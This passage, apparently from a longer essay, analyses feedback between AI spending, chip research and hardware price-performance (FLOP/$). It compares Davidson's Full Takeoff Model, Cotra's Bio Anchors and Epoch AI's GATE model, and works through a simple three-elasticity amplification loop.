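In the last column, research can never rise by more than 25 percent, because the human part alone takes 80 percent of the original time. Progress would get one small boost, and better chips could not lead to much more research.

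Davidson and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the simple example, if AI's part of the work takes no time and r is 5, keeping FLOP/$ growing at a constant rate requires the automated share to rise from 20 to 30 percent during one doubling of FLOP/$ and to 39 percent during the next. At 40 percent growth a year, a doubling takes about two years, so the share left to people has to shrink by around 7 percent a year. Growth accelerates if it shrinks faster.

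Recent progress makes this pace plausible for design work. OpenAI's engineers used o3, a 2025 model, when they began work on Jalapeño. By the end they were using early versions of GPT-6 Astra, which could work directly with Verilog, a standard language for describing circuits, and could almost run some design tools on their own.

Physical experiments are a harder limit. If thinking is 60 percent of chip research, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume, automating 20 percent of all research means automating a third of the thinking. AI could go on to automate the rest of the thinking, but the other 40 percent of research consists of wafers, machines and laboratories. In the fixed-proportions example, with steady growth of 40 percent a year, AI would take about ten years to automate all the thinking it can, or less if growth accelerates. After that, companies would need robots to run experiments,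 better simulations to replace them, or money to buy more equipment.

The value of r may also be wrong for AI. It comes from decades in which companies added engineers, laboratories and test wafers together and fairly slowly. AI adds only thinking, and thousands of copies of the same model may pursue similar ideas. If a third of past progress came from research outside the industry, r would be about 3.5 and the threshold would be 29 percent. For research on accelerators alone, the earlier section's estimate of r is about 2, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. This lower r may be the better guide for the next few years, because AI has so far helped much more with designing chips than with developing the processes that make them.

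## Models of the whole loop and why they disagree

Several forecasters have modeled the whole loop. Their models start from nearly the same past trend in FLOP/$ but differ widely in how far extra money would change that trend.

### Forecasts with a fixed hardware trend

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which forecasters call Bio Anchors, estimated when developers could afford to train AI able to transform the economy. The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that Cotra assumed FLOP/$ would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32 percent a year, until it neared a maximum. In the model, spending on the largest training run also doubled every 2.5 years until it reached 1 percent of US GDP, then grew 3 percent a year. This spending had no effect on FLOP/$, so after ten years a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing whether developers had spent a billion dollars or a trillion.

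Using a fixed trend avoids the need to estimate a feedback effect, but the trend can be the wrong one. Machine-learning GPUs improved by 40 percent a year before the boom, which compounds to 29-fold over ten years. At the 49 percent a year Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the ten-year gain is 54-fold. Much of Cotra's shortfall therefore comes from the choice of chips to extrapolate, so it is poor evidence that demand sped up chip progress.

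More recent work focuses more on how much hardware developers can get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth in computing will slow, and AI progress with it, because returns are too uncertain and costs too large for investors to fund an enormous expansion all at once. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion.

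Spending hasn't slowed yet, but simple arithmetic supports the forecast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Three more years at Anthropic's pace would raise its yearly spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion, more than twice what the four largest buyers will probably spend on all their capital goods in 2027. One developer's computing can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while if it takes a larger share of them, but that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

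### The Full Takeoff Model

In 2023 Davidson replaced Cotra's fixed lines with quantities that affect one another. His Full Takeoff Model estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. It moves forward in short steps, and each step has the same four parts:

- Calculate the effective compute of the largest training run.
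- Convert effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. On Davidson's best guess, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20 percent and 10^36 for everything, counted in FLOP with 2020 algorithms.
- Add AI's labour to people's labour in hardware research, software research and the wider economy.
- Work out the new levels of FLOP/$, software, chip output, GDP and spending, and start again.

The effects of human investment and automation multiply. If companies double their investment in hardware research and AI doubles what a given investment achieves, the research achieves four times as much. Laboratories and machines limit how much AI labour can add. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would speed up hardware progress about 100-fold.

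Investment in the model mostly follows preset rules. Once AI can automate about 6 percent of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its value, and growth in the labour and equipment devoted to hardware research jumps from about 4 percent a year to 17 percent, until they reach 1 percent of world GDP. Chip output grows at the rate Davidson guessed from wartime factories and TSMC's record. The share of the world's computing used in the largest training run doubles or triples each year until it reaches about 10 percent.

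In the model, spending responds to GDP, not directly to cheaper chips. If economic growth rises from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on training grows 4 percentage points faster. Davidson concedes that he did not model the incentives to invest and calls the substitute assumptions "hacky". The boom has already exposed a problem with them. In the model, spending on accelerators and spending on chip research take off at the same moment, but accelerator spending tripled from 2023 to 2024 while chip companies' research spending grew only about 9 percent a year after inflation.

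Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with settings drawn at random from his ranges. The median doubling times show when the feedback becomes strong:

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | FLOP/$ | Software | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

*Doubling times in years.*

Annual growth in FLOP/$ rises only from 25 to 29 percent between the first two rows, then reaches 78 percent and finally about tenfold. The model's hardware progress therefore stays close to a fixed trend for most of the period and accelerates when AI does a large part of the research. The last row is hard to believe, since chips take months to make and factories take years to build. Davidson includes a delay between hardware research and finished chips but leaves out several other delays, and he lengthened his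 forecast to allow for them.

Davidson's results are not very sensitive to the returns to hardware research. He moved each setting from a cautious value to an aggressive one and ranked the effects on the speed of takeoff. The computing needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by how much less computing 20 percent automation needs, the penalty for researchers working in parallel, and the returns to software research. The returns to hardware research were not among the seven settings he listed, but the penalty for parallel work slows progress in hardware as well as software.

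In a rough calculation that leaves out AI's help with the research, doubling the speed of hardware progress shortens the time between 20 percent and full automation by only about a quarter. Effective compute has to increase 10,000-fold over that period. If developers get a factor of ten by using a larger share of existing chips, the other factor of 1,000 has to come from chip output, software and FLOP/$. On Davidson's figures, chip output grows at a continuous rate of 22 percent a year and software at 31 percent. If FLOP/$ grows at 26 percent, the three together need 8.7 years (6.9 ÷ 0.79, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9). If FLOP/$ grows twice as fast, they need 6.6 years.

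The ranking also depends on how widely each setting can vary. Davidson's historical estimates of r are all high, from 4.3 to 7.1. If he had allowed for the value of 2 that fits research on accelerators alone, hardware might have ranked higher.

### GATE and its planner

In Epoch AI's *GATE*, investment depends on what AI will be worth. The development module turns money for chips, factories and research into effective compute. The automation module uses effective compute to determine the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" to do them. The macroeconomic module combines these workers with people and ordinary capital to produce world output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

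One imaginary planner makes all the decisions, dividing world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. In the basic version, the planner knows how AI will develop and chooses the plan that maximizes the total value of people's consumption over many decades, giving less weight to later consumption.

Hardware improves according to an equation of the same family as Davidson's:

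growth rate of FLOP/$ = θ × R^λ ÷ H^φ × room left

R is yearly spending on hardware research, H is the current level of FLOP/$, and θ sets the overall productivity of research. "Room left" starts at 1 and falls to 0 as hardware approaches its physical limit. It falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, so with the default limit of 100,000 times today's level, a tenfold gain brings it to 0.8.

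| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research at the start, per year | $100 billion | $10 billion–$1 trillion |
| λ, response to research spending | 0.14 | 0.0625–1 |
| φ, how fast progress gets harder | 0.077 | 0.01–1 |
| Best possible FLOP/$, relative to the start | 100,000 times | 1,000–10 million times |
| Exponent of adjustment costs | 4 | 3–5 |
| Timescale of adjustment costs | 2 years | 1–4 years |

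If limits are far away, FLOP/$ grows λ ÷ φ times as fast as research spending in the long run. This ratio is about 1.8 at the default values, compared with Davidson's 5.2. The extremes of the parameter ranges give 0.06 and 100, so a user can choose values that make hardware research almost useless or extremely productive.

The gap between 1.8 and 5.2 is surprising, because GATE's default starts from Davidson's estimate. Its developers first took a λ of 0.4 from data on Stockfish, a chess program, which had by far the best records of research effort. They divided 0.4 by 5.2 to get φ. They then multiplied λ by 0.35, reasoning that research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, but left φ alone. Davidson had already measured research in dollars, so this second step lowers the return to each dollar well below the historical figure. A lower figure is defensible for a sudden boom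 in which much of the money goes into engineers' pay, but it is harder to defend as a long-run value.

The consequences are large:

| Growth of FLOP/$ | Bio Anchors | Davidson's research equation | GATE's research equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 28% | 26% | 27.5% |
| Just after yearly research doubles | 28% | 52% | 30% |
| After ten years of research growing 17% a year | 28% | 61% | 28% |
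| In the long run, with research growing 17% a year | 28% | 88% | 31% |

*Continuous yearly rates, ignoring physical limits. Davidson's column uses r = 5.2 and no parallel-work penalty.*

All three models start with growth rates within two percentage points of each other. Over the next ten years, hardware progress under GATE's default settings almost matches Cotra's fixed trend unless research spending rises enormously. Even ten times as much research would raise growth only to 38 percent. Adding a penalty for parallel work to Davidson's equation would narrow the gap but not close it.

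### The cost of expanding quickly

GATE has no fixed waiting time for new factories. Buyers can expand as quickly as they like, but the cost rises steeply with the speed. If x is the new computing added per year as a share of the existing stock, T the timescale and χ (chi) the exponent, then:

cost compared with the ordinary price = ((1 + T × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × T × x)

| Computing added per year, as a share of the stock | χ = 3 | χ = 4 | χ = 5 |
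|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |

*T = 2 years.*

The second row is roughly what is needed to keep the amount of computing hardware constant, because GATE assumes that 30 percent of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

A budget that would add 100 percent of the stock at the ordinary price adds 46 percent with an exponent of 3, 37 percent with 4 and 31 percent with 5. Doubling that budget increases the new computing by only 48, 41 or 36 percent, respectively. Higher adjustment costs therefore weaken the link from spending to computing and increase the savings from spreading purchases over time. At the default exponent, adding half the stock in each of two years costs less than half as much as adding all of it in one. Higher adjustment costs also favour software research, which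 improves chips already installed.

Because the formula counts computing rather than chips, it applies the same penalty to better chips as to more chips. In the example above, doubling FLOP/$ on a fixed budget raises new computing by only 41 percent. Factories can often make a better design on machines they already have, so the formula probably understates the value of hardware progress during a boom.

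The default costs also look too steep for the boom so far. If the stock of AI computing has grown as fast as sales, about 2.5-fold a year, the formula puts the cost at nearly nine times the ordinary price, and at about four times even with an exponent of 3. Yet the H100 became slightly cheaper between 2023 and 2025. AI companies could expand this fast because they took over factory capacity that had served phones and PCs. The formula leaves out this possibility, though steeper costs may be more realistic once that capacity runs out. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but useful as a starting point for argument.

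### A $25 trillion recommendation

Even with these costs, the planner would spend far more than anyone does. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GATE's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 60 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on all capital goods that year. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner would be worth a great deal.

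GATE has optional settings that make investment more realistic. One makes the planner undervalue research, to reflect that companies capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. This barely changed investment in 2025. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks cut investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain the remaining gap between modeled and actual investment, but they take the result as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

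That inference seems weak because the planner collects every benefit of AI, never has to borrow, and in the basic version is certain of the outcome. Epoch AI later called the $25 trillion result dubious. When it released *GATE*, it recommended using the model for its general dynamics rather than its numbers, and it warns in its software guide that some results may be errors in the search for the best plan.

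A more robust qualitative result is that investment rises well before AI produces much value, because the planner is paying for future automation. The default settings may exaggerate this delay, since further automation starts only at about 70,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run in early 2025. Even if effective compute has grown 31-fold a year since then, the largest training runs had reached only a few hundred times the early-2025 level by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in about $17 billion that quarter, so substantial revenue has evidently come well before that threshold.

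GATE's broad conclusions depend less on the returns to chip research than the debate about r might suggest. Even with modest returns to both hardware and software research, its simulations reach enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, because more money can buy more chips and software can make up for slower hardware progress.

### Where the extra money goes

Neither model tracks how much spending goes to higher prices when chips are scarce. Davidson treats "dollars spent on FLOP" as roughly the number of chips in the world, and FLOP/$ as FLOP per chip. He states that this ignores the higher prices buyers would pay as demand rises. If buyers double their spending and the price of a given chip rises by half, they get 33 percent more chips. The model should then record a 33 percent increase in spending, even though actual spending doubled.

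This does little harm to his forecast of total computing, as long as his guess about chip output is right. It is a bigger problem for estimating how demand affects hardware, because the model leaves out the other 67 points of additional spending, which suppliers could use for factories and research.

GATE makes rapid expansion expensive, but it treats the extra cost as resources used up. In a real shortage, much of that cost is profit for sellers, and a model with prices would have to specify how much of that profit goes to research, new factories and shareholders.

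GATE also leaves out competition. Its planner would never pay for the two-developer race described earlier, in which rivals quadruple their spending to divide the same prize. Golub points out that companies in winner-take-all markets may invest too much in the hope of a monopoly. GATE could therefore predict too much investment, because the planner counts benefits that companies can't capture, or too little, because it ignores the private rewards of beating a rival. GATE also produces no chip prices, wages or interest rates, so economists can't check it against those market figures.

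Another reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, judged that GATE is better than Davidson's earlier model at representing how AI earns money through automation and how that money funds more factories.

### A minimal loop

Three numbers are enough to show why small disagreements about the links can produce large disagreements about the whole:

- a is the percentage rise in spending on chips when FLOP/$ improves by 1 percent.
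- b is the percentage rise in cumulative research when spending rises by 1 percent.
- r is the percentage rise in FLOP/$ when cumulative research rises by 1 percent.

Say something outside the loop, such as a popular new AI product, raises spending by d percent. For small changes:

total rise in spending = d + a × rise in FLOP/$

rise in FLOP/$ = r × b × total rise in spending

Putting the second line into the first gives:

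total rise in spending = d ÷ (1 − a × b × r)

With a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and r = 5.2, an outside rise of 10 percent in spending increases cumulative research by 2 percent. That improves FLOP/$ by 10.4 percent, which raises spending by another 5.2 percent. The next round adds 2.7 percent and the one after that 1.4 percent. In total, spending rises 20.8 percent, about 2.1 times the initial rise.

| a | b | r | a × b × r | Rise in spending, compared with the original push |
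|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 1.04 | no finite answer |
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 5.2 | −0.31 | 0.8 times |

*The values are illustrative and describe the long run.*

The value of a is the price elasticity of demand minus one. The last row therefore describes buyers who spend less when chips get better, so the loop dampens the original push. If a is zero, nothing amplifies the push, but chips still improve. With b = 0.2 and r = 5.2, a 10 percent rise in spending would eventually raise FLOP/$ by about 10 percent.

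When the product exceeds 1, each round is larger than the last, and the sum has no limit. With a product of 1.04, the rounds are 10, 10.4, 10.8 and 11.2 percent. This growth is slow, since each round could take many years. Falling returns or a shortage of money would eventually stop it, but the formula shows only that something outside these three numbers has to set the limit.

The full effect also takes a long time to arrive, because a lasting rise in yearly research changes the accumulated stock slowly. If research had been growing at 5 percent a year, only 22 percent of the eventual effect on the stock would arrive within five years and 39 percent within ten. For the row with an amplification of 2.1, the amplification would be at most 1.13 after five years and 1.26 after ten. A strong loop and a weak one would therefore look almost the same in the data available today.

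### Why the links are hard to measure

Economists can't estimate a, b and r directly from the historical record, because each quantity in the loop affects the others. In the example with a = 0.5 and b × r = 1.04, suppose an outside push raises demand by 10 percent and an unrelated discovery improves FLOP/$ by 10 percent. After all the rounds of feedback, spending is up 31 percent and FLOP/$ is up 42.5 percent. Dividing the growth in spending by the growth in FLOP/$ gives an estimate of 0.74 for a, and the inverse gives 1.36 for b × r. Both estimates are too high, because each attributes to one link changes that were partly caused by the other link and the outside pushes.

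Estimates of b are especially sensitive to assumptions. If the eightfold growth in NVIDIA's revenue caused all of the 2.5-fold growth in its research spending, b is about 0.44 (the logarithm of 2.5 divided by the logarithm of 8). With a = 0.5 and r = 5.2, the loop would then have no finite answer. But NVIDIA's research spending had grown just as fast before the boom, which is consistent with b near zero. Across the industry, research has grown about 4 percentage points a year faster than before while accelerator spending has at least tripled, which implies that b is at most about 0.07 so far. These estimates use yearly research, which matches cumulative research only in the long run.

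Davidson fitted the return r to years in which cumulative research grew only 5 to 8 percent a year, so the fit doesn't measure how much effort companies waste when budgets jump.

The delays also differ at each link, from weeks for prices to several years for new factories and research. An economist who compares spending and FLOP/$ in the same year will mostly see price changes and designs that companies began before the surge. Comparing spending with FLOP/$ five years later gives research time to have an effect, but other causes may also have changed FLOP/$ in those years. GATE doesn't need a fixed delay because its planner can pay to go faster. Real buyers often can't do that, because extra spending can only speed up factory construction so much.

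Much of today's investment also depends on expectations. Spending can double or fall because investors have changed their minds about AI in 2030, even if this year's chips and revenue stay the same. The value of a would then shift with investors' expectations. In GATE, adding doubt about the future cut the planner's investment by more than a third, with the technology unchanged.

Finally, a few companies set the prices that go into FLOP/$. A cut in a seller's margin looks like technical progress, and a higher margin during a shortage makes it look as if demand has made the technology worse. To separate changes in margins from changes in technology, economists would need the production costs of individual chips, which chipmakers rarely disclose.
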